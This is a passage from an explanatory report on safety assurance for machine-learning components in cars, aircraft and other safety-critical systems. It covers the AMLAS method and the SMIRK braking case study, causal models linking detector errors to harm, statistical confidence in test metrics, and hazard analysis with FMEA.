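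There are good arguments for common rules. A detector trained on few images of people in the dark has the same weakness wherever it is used, and its supplier should not have to describe the training data differently to every customer. Common rules would also give a sector with no experience of ML a starting point. But car and aircraft regulators already know their hazards and have ways to approve products. A second set of duties could make engineers prove the same thing twice, perhaps under different definitions. Draft EU guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, give "safety component" its own meaning under the Act, independent of its meaning in sector laws, so a lift maker might find that a part is a safety component under one law but not the other.

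Writing common rules has also been slow. The EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties for AI in products until August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes this partly to delays in the supporting standards. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation had a positive result, and to leave comments from that consultation for the next version. They describe this as exceptional and temporary. Under this procedure, the first published version of a standard may still use "risk" in a confusing way even if a safety engineer pointed out the problem in the draft.

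The National Academies committee considers it essential to harmonise the two kinds of standards. It expects TS 22440 to become a foundation for sector standards, including those for cars and industrial machinery. This would divide the work sensibly, with a common document describing how to examine a learned component and each sector deciding which hazards matter and how much risk is tolerable. But the sectors would have to adopt TS 22440 once it exists, and they may prefer the documents they have already written.

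### Do the sectors need different standards?

Separate standards can reflect real differences between industries rather than a failure of coordination. The same committee notes that the US aviation regulator generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, whereas the US car regulator more often gets involved near the end. An aviation standard can therefore set objectives for each stage of development, for an official to check along the way. The aviation draft's limit on critical functions is also reasonable for an industry with little experience of certifying ML. A car maker could hardly accept the same limit, because detecting pedestrians is among an automated car's most safety-critical functions.

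Some of the boundaries between documents are deliberate too. For example, ISO says that ISO/PAS 8800 applies to an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance, but ISO 21448 does not, because the unit doesn't need to understand the traffic around it. The people writing these documents also evidently know about one another's work. ISO explains how ISO/PAS 8800 relates to five other publications, and says that it adapts the general framework of TR 5469 to road vehicles. In aviation, *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, an article about the method at the core of the new standard, compares guidance from aviation, cars and industry, including AMLAS and a Concept Paper from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator.

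However, differences between sectors explain only part of the variation. They can explain why aviation and car standards set different limits on risk or require evidence at different times, but not why two documents that both apply to AI products define AI differently, since a neural network is the same kind of system in an aircraft as anywhere else. They also cannot explain why there is no method for connecting vehicle requirements to data requirements, because that gap lies between documents written for the same industry. Whether the professions would be better off with one model or several is a wider question, but the sectors could share a definition of "AI system" without giving up much that they need.

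### Separate conferences and different measures of success

Researchers could have filled some of these gaps, but they also work in separate communities. ML researchers typically meet at large general conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, while safety researchers have their own, such as SAFECOMP. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) counted the communities' publications. They suspected that researchers were putting much more effort into using ML in safety-critical systems than into checking whether the resulting systems were safe.

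They chose five safety venues, five in software engineering and six in ML, and looked through the titles published from 2015 to 2020 for words about both safety and ML. They then read the abstracts and introductions of likely papers, and added relevant papers that they already knew. This left 140 papers, a few of which fell into more than one group:

- 38 used ML in the design of safety-critical systems.
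- 36 examined the safety of systems that contained ML.
- 74 used ML as a tool for analysing safety, for example to estimate how weather contributes to train derailments.

The first two numbers are almost equal, which surprised Askarpour and colleagues. They suspected that their search had missed papers that used ML in a dangerous system without mentioning safety, so they searched two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport for ML words alone. In six years, both conferences had published many papers on using ML, but one had published none on the safety of systems containing ML and the other only a couple. The wider search made it easier to find papers that used ML without mentioning safety, but it would not have hidden papers about safety, so the near-absence of safety papers is striking.

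Askarpour and colleagues also concluded that ML researchers tend to ignore the effect of ML on safety. Their figures only partly support this. They found 19 papers on the safety of systems containing ML in ML venues and 15 in safety venues, where most of the papers used ML as a tool. But large ML conferences publish far more papers overall, so 19 is a much smaller share of their output. Some of the ML papers may also have little to do with accidents. The survey's list includes two on "safe screening", a mathematical technique for discarding variables from a calculation without changing its answer.

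The survey is out of date because it ends in 2020, and it found that interest in the safety of systems containing ML was rising that year. Silva and Oduro's much larger count from 2026 measured how definitions of safety differ, so it does not show whether the communities have moved closer together. In 2025, the National Academies committee still saw a need for conferences that bring the communities together, though it named a few newer events that already help, such as the Conference on Robot Learning.

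Meeting more often may not be enough while the communities reward different results. ML researchers often compare algorithms on a shared set of test data, so everyone can recognise a higher score as an achievement. A safety researcher may spend a year on a convincing argument about one vehicle, which is hard to rank against an argument about another. The National Academies report describes one shared test, RobustBench, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberate attacks. The best models have not scored much above 70 per cent. The test gives ML researchers a clear target, but a safety engineer cannot tell from the score whether a car will fail to detect a pedestrian at night.

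A different kind of test might serve both groups. The National Academies committee suggests something like a driving test for automated cars, in which a qualified observer watches the car demonstrate a set of skills in various light and weather conditions. If the results included a separate score for handling pedestrians on unlit streets, ML researchers could compete to improve it and safety engineers could use it in a safety case. Somebody would first have to decide how dark the street should be, and the right level may differ between a city taxi and a lorry on a country road.

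## How does AMLAS divide the work between safety engineers and ML developers?

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is the most developed attempt to give safety engineers and ML developers a shared procedure. It adds safety work to each stage of ML development and ends with a safety case for the learned component. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it for safety engineers who need to know how the component affects system hazards, and for ML developers who have to meet safety requirements. They expect readers to know the basics of machine learning, safety engineering and autonomous systems, but many people in each profession start without some of this knowledge.

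### Six stages and what passes between them

The 2021 version divides the six stages into 17 activities. Each activity produces something that later ones use, such as a list of requirements, a data set or a test report. Hawkins and colleagues call these products artefacts and give each one a letter. A safety engineer who asks for artefact H and an ML developer who supplies it should therefore both mean the ML safety requirements. The team can also return to earlier activities. For example, if the component fails in fog, the team may have to collect more foggy images or reconsider the requirements.

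| Stage and work | Input | Artefacts handed on | Claim they support | Who does it, where the guidance says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping: decide which safety requirements fall on the component | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment | Domain experts or regulations supply the system requirements and the tolerable risk |
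| 2. Safety requirements: turn them into something measurable | Safety requirements for the component | ML safety requirements on performance and robustness; results of checking them | The ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the originals | Domain experts review them, and interpret risk thresholds with ML developers |
| 3. Data management: specify, collect and check data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements; development, internal test and verification data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | A data collection team, which hides the verification data from developers |
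| 4. Model learning: train candidates and choose one | Development and internal test data; ML safety requirements | The model; a log of decisions; internal test results | The development of the model was sufficient | ML developers |
| 5. Model verification: test the model or prove properties of it | The model; verification data; ML safety requirements | Verification results and log | The model meets each ML safety requirement | People sufficiently independent of the developers |
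| 6. Deployment: put the model into the system and test it there | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system | Not stated |

The last column has little in it because Hawkins and colleagues mostly specify what an activity must produce and leave each project to decide who produces it. They don't list system engineers among the intended users, although the first and last stages depend on a system description that a system engineer would normally write. A company that adopted AMLAS would still have to assign these jobs, so the method would only partly resolve unclear duties like those at the semiconductor company.

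AMLAS's guidance on dividing the work is firmest for verification. Developers who see the verification images can adjust the model to handle those images without fixing the underlying weakness, so a separate team or organisation may need to collect the images for a critical component. Whoever collects them should look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

They also have to report the results in terms that are meaningful to the safety engineer. Suppose a mathematical proof shows that a network gives the same answer for one image as long as no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Hawkins and colleagues point out that this is little help in judging whether the network works in rain. AMLAS makes translating such results part of the verification work instead of leaving it to the safety engineer.

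### Filling in an argument pattern

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a piece of a safety case with blanks to fill in. The patterns are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw safety arguments. Claims sit at the top, smaller claims support them, and evidence sits at the bottom. Other boxes hold context and assumptions. The first claim in AMLAS is "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment". A project replaces the words in curly brackets with the name of its component and attaches the documents that define the requirements and the environment.

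The verification pattern works in the same way, and the team fills in a copy for every ML safety requirement. Its top claim is that the component meets the requirement. If the team relies on tests, it must also support four smaller claims:

- The people who verified the model were independent of those who developed it.
- The model meets the requirement on the test data.
- The test data are sufficient for the conditions in which the system will operate.
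- The test platform is close enough to the real one.

A score of 99 per cent supports only the second of these. The pattern gives the safety engineer a reason to ask about the others. It also provides the links between tests, contexts and hazards that Fang and Johnson found missing.

### One requirement, from hazard to claim

The fullest public example comes from SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that runs only in a simulator. A Swedish research institute and several companies built it in a two-year project. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they describe what they believe was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its authors, although those authors gave them a workshop. They kept the driving conditions easy, with clear daylight, country roads, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

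At a workshop, people from all the partner organisations identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that was not a pedestrian, which they called ghost braking. The system safety requirement was to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. For the first hazard, this became a requirement to identify pedestrians whenever the radar showed an object less than four seconds from collision. The team then specified that the component could miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.

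Reviewers next inspected the requirements, each from a perspective suited to their expertise. They added two missing requirements: the component must recognise pedestrians of any size, and it must recognise them regardless of appearance.

In the data stage, the team linked the 7 per cent limit to a requirement that the images include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. The simulator had eight pedestrian figures, and the developers trained the detector on three of them, all adults in casual or business clothes. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

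Engineers from a company that had taken no part in the training then verified the model. In 92,592 images within 50 metres, the detector missed a pedestrian 165 times, or 0.18 per cent. But it also produced twice as many false positives as the requirements allowed. The team had foreseen this kind of problem and added a "safety cage", which uses a second learned model to reject images that look unlike the training data. The cage brought false positives well below the limit, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Misses rose to 2,927, or 3.2 per cent, which was still within the 7 per cent limit.

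The published breakdown shows that the cage's rejections added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and that 2,546 of these were images of the construction worker. With the cage on, SMIRK missed him in more than 8 per cent of the images within 50 metres. The paper gives the counts but does not calculate this rate. It examines children separately as the most troublesome group, and the results for them easily passed.

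This result does not break the 7 per cent limit, which applies to all pedestrians together, but it casts doubt on whether the detector meets the requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance. The likely cause is that nobody in the training images was dressed like a construction worker. AMLAS requires evidence that each data set meets the data requirements, but SMIRK's data sets covered all the types of pedestrian only when combined. The team used different pedestrian figures in different data sets because the simulated scenes varied so little that testing on a familiar figure would have shown little about how the detector handled new people.

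In the verification pattern, the claim would be that the component misses at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the 3.2 per cent miss rate would be the evidence. The claim is true, but a construction worker would have good reason to object to it. To notice the problem, a safety engineer would have to ask for a breakdown by type of person of the misses that remained after the team switched the cage on, and the pattern doesn't prompt that question.

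Finally, the team tested the whole braking system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK began braking immediately in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK had met its requirement to begin braking, but the safety case for a whole car would still have to deal with the collision.

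### What changed between 2021 and 2025

The journal version by Paterson and colleagues keeps the six stages but reworks the last one. The 2021 version required the team to predict and log how the component would go wrong, so that engineers could design the rest of the system to cope. For example, because people do not vanish, the car's software could ignore a gap of a few frames in which the detector failed to detect a pedestrian it had already found.

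The 2025 version replaces this log with a record of deployment assumptions, such as which sensors, computer and software libraries the system will use. The team checks these assumptions against the real platform and tests the component again. Suppose developers train a detector with one software library, but the car's small computer needs a lighter one that stores the model's parameters less precisely. The detector may then perform worse, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. These changes bring the total to 18 activities and increase the lettered artefacts from 34 to 36.

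In the new record, the cheaper camera lens, which did not fit into Fang and Johnson's model, would be a violated assumption. Paterson and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of monitoring after deployment: online monitoring, which checks whether the component still meets its requirements while it runs, and offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements are still the right ones.

But the 2025 version no longer has an artefact specifically for recording how the detector fails, which a safety engineer needs to know. Paterson and colleagues treat backups and recovery as duties of the wider system. The verification results may contain information about failures, but the safety engineer now has to look for it there.

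The 2025 version also works through a single example, a stop-sign detector, whereas the 2021 version had 52 short and mostly unrelated ones. The detector has to find a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Paterson and colleagues turn these three requirements into one for the ML developer, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Mean average precision is a standard score that combines missed objects, false detections and position errors.

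With a single score, a detector could place signs more accurately but miss more of them and still get the same result. Both versions of AMLAS warn against relying on one measure. Paterson and colleagues say a project must justify the figure of 0.90, but the check they describe for position would show only that a detector with too low a score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. The safety engineer needs to know that a detector with a high enough score keeps within the limit.

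### What the case studies found hard

Paterson and colleagues summarise three other applications. The AI Clinician recommends treatment for sepsis, like the system in McDermid and Jia's case study. Its team struggled most with the first two stages, because the illness and the hospital setting are complex and uncertain. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model could lead to them. Another team applied the whole method to a wildfire alert system, whose two main hazards were a missed fire and a false alarm.

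The third application helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer and is already in clinical use. After deployment, its team found hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, which supports the decision to treat deployment as more than a final test.

None of these accounts measures communication between the professions. The clearest observation comes from the SMIRK project, where the team spent substantial time agreeing on what a "false positive" was. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and the test compares it with the correct box. If the area that the boxes share is less than half the area they cover together, the detection counts as a false positive. A box that is much too small can therefore count as a false positive even though a pedestrian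 is there and the car should brake. Newcomers asked how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive. The team decided to use "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car.

AMLAS did not prevent this confusion, but it may have helped to expose it, because the team had to connect a limit on false positives to the hazard of ghost braking. There was no comparable team working without AMLAS, so this cannot be confirmed. The project had another problem that better vocabulary could not solve, which was that the companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply legal liability. The team therefore largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. A company building a real car would need that record to show who was responsible for each part of the argument.

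### The argument around the component

AMLAS assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the system. This assumption appears in the first argument pattern, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify it.

York's companion guidance, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), deals with this wider system. Paterson and colleagues say that a project must combine AMLAS with SACE or with a standard for its own sector. The SMIRK team combined it with ISO 21448 and found that the two fitted together well. They used ISO 21448 to consider the sensors, software and brakes, and AMLAS to organise the evidence about the learned component. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which York researchers proposed in 2025, covers ethical concerns such as privacy and equity as well as safety.

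### Paperwork, sufficient evidence and other kinds of ML

AMLAS takes a lot of work. SMIRK needed 34 artefacts and a large safety case to cover a single pedestrian in good weather. Some artefacts, such as the data sets, the model and the test results, would have existed anyway, but the logs, justifications and filled-in patterns were mostly extra. Paterson and colleagues reply that teams can save effort by reusing patterns, and they intend the safety work to run alongside development. SMIRK's developers also found that they could start with a rough prototype and still use what they learned from it. But Paterson and colleagues accept that larger projects will need better tools, and warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous.

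A harder problem is that the patterns repeatedly require "sufficient" data, tests or independence without defining how much is sufficient. No single figure could suit both an eye clinic and a car, so Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to take their criteria for acceptable risk from existing systems, standards and people who know the setting. The SMIRK team, for example, required 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres and took that figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance, which offers its examples only for clarification. The team checked the figure in a feasibility study and system tests, which could show that SMIRK worked with this requirement in the simulator but not that the remaining misses would be tolerable on a road. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet settled how to define precise measures for ML safety requirements or how to justify the data requirements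 on safety grounds.

AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning that finishes before deployment. In 2021 the AMLAS team suggested that the requirements and data stages could also help with reinforcement learning, and the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning, gives this some support. In 2025 the team still listed reinforcement learning and continuous assurance during operation as future work, and said in a footnote that generative AI, such as large language models, was not their primary concern. Extending AMLAS to those models would be difficult from the first stage, which requires a description of the system and the component's role in it. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know which systems other companies will build with it.

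## How can measured model errors be connected to harm caused by the system?

A project that follows AMLAS has to show that its detector performs well enough, but it has to set the required level of performance itself. To do that, the team needs to trace how a detector error could lead to injury. A second kind of shared model describes this path as a chain of causes, with the ML developer's test results near one end and the safety engineer's hazards near the other.

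### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

The best computer vision algorithm that the National Academies committee cites classifies 97.0 per cent of images correctly on ImageNet, which is an error rate of 3.0 per cent. The committee compares this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. It concludes that existing ML methods alone cannot close this gap, so safety engineers have to design systems that stay safe when the learned component is wrong, for instance by adding radar.

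That conclusion is sensible, but dividing the model's 3 per cent error rate by 10⁻⁹ does not show that ML is 30 million times too unreliable. The 97.0 per cent accuracy figure is measured per image. It comes from a 2019 paper and is probably a "top-5" score, meaning an answer is correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. The committee gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, but aviation engineers usually state such limits per flight hour. To convert one figure into the other, a team has to know how many images the system processes in an hour, how many errors in a row make it act dangerously, and how often a dangerous action hurts someone.

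### From a gap in the data to a collision

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapted a chain that engineers already used for conventional computer systems, in which a fault leads to an error and the error leads to a failure. For the self-guided warehouse vehicle, the chain might run as follows:

1. Cause: the training images include very few people crouching.
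2. Performance insufficiency: the detector is poor at recognising crouching people.
3. Triggering condition: someone crouches at a low shelf in the vehicle's path.
4. Model error: the detector reports that nobody is there.
5. Hazardous behaviour: the rest of the software does not correct the error, and the vehicle drives on.
6. Harm: the vehicle hits the person.

Burton's causal chain ends at the unsafe action, so someone still has to work out how likely harm is, based on the vehicle and its surroundings. He addresses the insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers and leaves broken hardware and programming bugs to existing standards. He also proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, refer to a causal model, and the published version includes one.

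Each profession can break the chain at a different point. The ML developer can collect images of people crouching, and the system engineer can add a proximity sensor that stops the vehicle when the detector fails. The safety engineer can check whether anything is in place against each cause. Burton suggests doing this with a table similar to a failure mode and effects analysis. These rows are simplified from his example of a pedestrian detector in an automated car:

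| Error | Cause | Measure during design | Measure during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | The network is sensitive to minor changes in the image | Training on deliberately altered images | Certificates of how much an image can change without changing the output |
| Missed pedestrian | The specification and data do not cover the situation | A balanced training set | Comparison with data from other sensors |
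| False detection | Conditions have shifted since training | None | A check for images unlike the training data |
| Wrong type of object | The network's confidence scores do not match its accuracy | Adjustment of the scores | None |

The table can also change what the ML developer aims for. Burton notes that later processing can often filter out false detections but may have no effective way to detect a missed pedestrian. The developer can therefore accept more false detections if the model then misses fewer pedestrians. A developer who only wanted the best overall score would have no reason to do this.

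### A contract for the detector

Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, so Burton states the safety requirement as a contract:

for every input i: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) must be true

A stands for assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system, M for the ML system, including any processing after the model, and G for the guarantees its output must meet. In the warehouse, A might be that the lights are on and the lens is clean. G might be that the system never misses a person within 3 metres in more than three images in a row. At ten images a second, three misses use up 0.6 metres of the vehicle's 0.7-metre margin. If the lights go out, the guarantee no longer applies, and some other part of the system has to stop the vehicle.

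A team cannot test every input, and no detector is perfect, so Burton makes the contract probabilistic. The detector must meet the guarantees on a large enough share of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, with common inputs counting for more. Burton calls the minimum share the acceptance criterion. It specifies how much is enough, which Fang and Johnson's three-part model left out.

It is hard to know which inputs are common, and Burton accepts that nobody can fully describe this for something as complex as automated driving. In practice, a team counts passes and failures on a set of tests and gives each test equal weight, so the result depends on how it chose the tests. For example, the invented detector missed 1.4 per cent of people in one warehouse and almost 5 per cent in another, where more people crouched, so its test result could be either figure.

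### Four categories of evidence

Burton sorts the evidence that an ML system meets its acceptance criterion into four categories. The first is direct measurement of how often the whole system fails. This is closest to what the safety engineer wants to know, but it takes a huge number of tests if failures are rare, and counting failures does not explain why they happen.

The second category covers weaknesses in the model itself. ML developers can examine how its errors are distributed, test it on every relevant kind of situation, measure how much small changes to an image change its output, and check which parts of an image influenced that output. The distribution of errors matters because later processing can filter out scattered errors more easily than consecutive ones.

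The third is evidence that safeguards catch errors during operation. Burton measures this by diagnostic coverage, the proportion of errors of a given kind that the safeguards detect. He insists on a separate figure for each kind. For example, suppose a detector misses one person in 100. Half of the misses happen in the dark, and a radar check catches 99 per cent of those. The other half are people behind pallets, whom the radar cannot detect either. The system then misses about one person in 200, but a team that applied the 99 per cent figure to every miss might expect one in 10,000.

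The fourth category covers design changes, such as a narrower operational design domain (ODD), a different type of model or stricter rules for choosing training data. These changes make failures less likely, but the team has to repeat the measurements in the other categories to find out by how much.

Burton thinks a convincing argument will normally need several kinds of evidence to keep the remaining "leap of faith" small, but he gives no procedure for deciding when it is small enough. His acceptance criterion requires the pedestrian detector to detect each pedestrian within any sequence of N images, and he leaves each project to set N and the required rates. The paper includes no trial on a real system.

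He writes that safety researchers have described the structure of arguments without setting detailed criteria for the evidence, while ML researchers have improved individual measures without showing whether these are together enough for acceptable safety. He wants people who propose a method to show that it both improves some property of the model and reduces dangerous failures.

### Driving until the figure is convincing

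Some arithmetic shows how much testing direct measurement can take. Suppose an automated car has to average at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions, and its test fleet has not had any. If collisions happen at random and at a constant rate, with an average distance m between them, the chance of driving a distance d without one is

e^(−d/m)

The team wants to be 95 per cent confident, so a car that only just misses the target should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This requires d/m to be at least −ln(0.05), which is about 3, so the fleet has to drive about 11.5 million kilometres without a collision. A hundred cars averaging 50 kilometres per hour day and night would take 96 days. If they had one collision, the distance needed would rise to about 18 million kilometres.

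This calculation assumes that the test roads have the same mix of conditions as the roads where customers will drive. A fleet's record on dry motorways is poor evidence about wet city streets, and another 10 million kilometres of motorway driving would not make it better evidence. The calculation also assumes that the car does not change. Strictly speaking, the count restarts whenever the developer retrains the detector, although the team may be able to argue that some of the earlier driving still counts.

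### How far to trust a recall of 98 per cent

A test score can mislead for the same reasons as a distance driven without collisions. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, trained a network on images of German traffic signs and tested how well it recognised the roadworks sign. They imagined a motorway autopilot that has to hand control back to the driver at such a sign, so missing one could be dangerous. The network found 470 of 480 roadworks signs, a recall of 98 per cent.

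They then expressed this result in subjective logic, a method for calculating with opinions that may rest on little evidence. An opinion divides a total of 1 between belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, the shares are

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Before any tests, uncertainty is 1, and it falls as results come in. For the roadworks signs, belief is 0.975, disbelief is 0.021 and uncertainty is 0.004. From these values, Herd and Burton calculate with 95 per cent confidence that the true recall is between 95.6 and 99.1 per cent. They suggest that a cautious engineer should use the lower figure.

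The next step is to include doubts about the evidence itself. Each doubt moves some of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty, which widens the range. When Herd and Burton allowed for how well the network's confidence scores matched its accuracy, the bottom of the range fell to 94 per cent. They then tried different values for how much of the ODD the data set covered. The bottom was 91 per cent with 99 per cent coverage, and 70 per cent with 90 per cent coverage.

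Suppose a detector needs a recall of 98 per cent and achieves 99.5 per cent in testing, with 39,800 passes and 200 failures. The team is slightly unsure of the labels, so it assigns them a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01. By the same formulas, the estimated recall falls to about 99 per cent and the bottom of the range to about 97 per cent, which is below the target. The safety engineer can then accept the ML developer's figure of 99.5 per cent as accurate and still object that nobody has yet shown that the detector meets its target. Because the team has recorded its doubt about the labels, the engineer and developer can discuss whether to check the labels again.

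The method may give too much weight to small doubts, though. In this example, the doubt about the labels leaves an uncertainty of at least 0.01, about what 200 test images would give, so the other 39,800 images add almost nothing. Yet if the doubt means that up to 1 per cent of the results are wrong, the measured recall can be off by at most one percentage point. The result would be more reasonable if the doubt meant a 1 per cent chance that the whole test was worthless, but the calculation does not distinguish between the two meanings.

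The range also does not show whether the measured value is too high or too low. If the labels leave out people half hidden behind pallets, the real recall is probably lower than the measured one, and the team would learn more by relabelling some images than by widening the range. Herd and Burton say that someone still has to test how well their ranges reflect the actual statistical uncertainty.

### From a limit per flight to a limit per image

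Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts with the failure rate that a system can tolerate and works back to the performance its model needs. His example is a device that warns pilots taxiing towards a No Entry sign. It uses a neural network to detect the sign in each image from a forward-facing camera. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because pilots are supposed to look out for the signs themselves.

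US aviation guidance limits the probability of a minor failure to 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers divide such a limit among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. In Pai's example, sign detection gets a limit of 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an average flight encounters two of these signs, so he halves the limit to 2 failures in 10,000 signs.

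The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the camera has to detect the sign from 85 metres away. The pilot's reaction time and the braking distance take up about 66 metres, which leaves little more than a second to find the sign. In that time, the network processes twelve images. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so the warning fails if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

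P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of twelve. For p = 0.1, the result is about 5 in 100,000, which is well within the limit. The result reaches the limit at about p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss the sign in at most 10 per cent of images.

This fills the kind of gap Burton left, and it shows that the contrast between 97 per cent and 10⁻⁹ can be misleading. A network that misses one image in ten can meet a limit of 2 failures in 10,000. By the same formula, a network that missed 2 per cent of images would fail to confirm a sign less than once in a billion encounters.

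That last figure is far too optimistic, because the formula treats twelve images of nearly the same scene as twelve independent chances. Glare that hides the sign in the first image probably hides it in the others too. Suppose that one sign in 100 is so faded that the network never finds it, and that the network misses the remaining signs in 9 per cent of images. An ML developer would measure a miss rate of about 10 per cent and report that the network met its requirement. But the warning would fail for at least one sign in 100, which is 50 times the limit.

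Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but says that he uses the formula only to set the requirements and that engineers have to verify the finished component with data that are not independent either. This is reasonable if engineers test the warning on whole sequences of images, but a good score on single images cannot replace those tests. Engineers would need about 15,000 encounters with signs without a failure, by the same calculation as for collisions. Pai's own estimate of at least 26,393 independent samples concerns only the error rate per image.

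He also warns that this error rate may not hold if conditions drift from those in the data. His method does not yet cover false alarms, and he expects stricter requirements once it does.

Pai's paper also connects the two professions' meanings of risk. It shows that if every wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss of a yes-or-no classifier equals its probability of failure. A safety engineer can put that number into a fault tree, but has to judge separately how bad a failure would be.

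### When the surroundings are not as expected

Pai calculates how often a network may be wrong, while Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate how often a trained one will be. They use the probability that it misclassifies the next random input:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the network gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use. Burton's acceptance criterion uses the same weighting. Dong and colleagues try to estimate the profile from data instead of giving every test equal weight.

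They also get more information out of each labelled image. Earlier research on real image data sets found that pictures of different kinds of object differ by much more than the small changes researchers use to test robustness. A slightly altered picture of a person should therefore still show a person, so nobody has to label it again. The team can alter each image many times, estimate how often the network misclassifies the altered copies, and combine these estimates according to the operational profile. Dong and colleagues count only correct answers, because a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly robust but useless.

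Like Pai, they use fault trees to derive the limit for the learned component from a limit for the whole system. They also point out that a safety argument should count only errors that affect safety. For example, mistaking a red traffic light for a green one is dangerous, while the opposite mistake is mainly a nuisance.

Dong and colleagues' estimate can be badly wrong if the operational profile is inaccurate. For example, if an underwater vehicle moves from clear water to a murky estuary, λ may rise sharply even though nobody has changed the network. They therefore recommend continuing to monitor the main quantities in the estimate.

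Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose updating a system's safety estimate while it runs. Their example is a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and use a fault tree to find the conditions that contribute to it. They express these conditions in measurable units, such as centimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility in fog. A Bayesian network combines the measurements with what the team knows about the data and the model. When it starts to rain, the system recalculates how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

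This would help with a change like the murky water, as long as somebody had identified the condition and a sensor could measure it, but not with a person in unusual clothing if nobody had thought of clothing as a condition.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use an algorithm to refine the limits of the ODD from simulated drives. Some of the resulting rules are strange. For certain combinations of lighting and sun angle, a car travelling faster than about 57 kilometres per hour in heavy rain is inside the ODD if visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, but outside it if visibility is better. Lower visibility should not make driving in heavy rain safer, so a safety engineer would want an explanation before any car used these rules, even though they may fit the simulated drives.

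## Can joint hazard analysis serve as the common method?

A fault tree or a causal chain covers only the hazards and causes that somebody has thought of. Engineers look for these through hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Safety engineers, ML developers and system engineers could do this work together, and perhaps they need a shared activity more than a shared theory. They may never agree on a definition of assurance, but to fill in the row for a missed pedestrian in a hazard table, they have to agree on what counts as a miss, who could get hurt and who will fix the problem.

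Safety engineers and ML developers would still have to choose a method. The German car industry association (VDA, 2025) has a guide to choosing among risk analysis methods, including event tree analysis and common cause analysis. Research on ML has concentrated on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

### FMEA: how could each part fail?

In FMEA, a team lists what each part of a system has to do and works out how each function could fail. For every failure, it records the effect, the cause and any existing check, and gives three scores from 1 to 10. These are for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the failure is to catch in time). Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number (RPN), and the team works on the highest numbers first. With invented scores, part of the table for the warehouse detector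 might look like this:

| Failure | Effect (severity) | Cause (occurrence) | Existing check (detection) | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses someone crouching | Vehicle hits them (9) | Few crouching people in the training images (5) | Overall test score, which barely changes (8) | 360 |
| Reports a person too late | Vehicle hits them (9) | Overloaded computer (2) | Timing test (3) | 54 |
| Reports a person who is not there | Needless stop (2) | Reflections from plastic wrapping (8) | Log of stops (2) | 32 |

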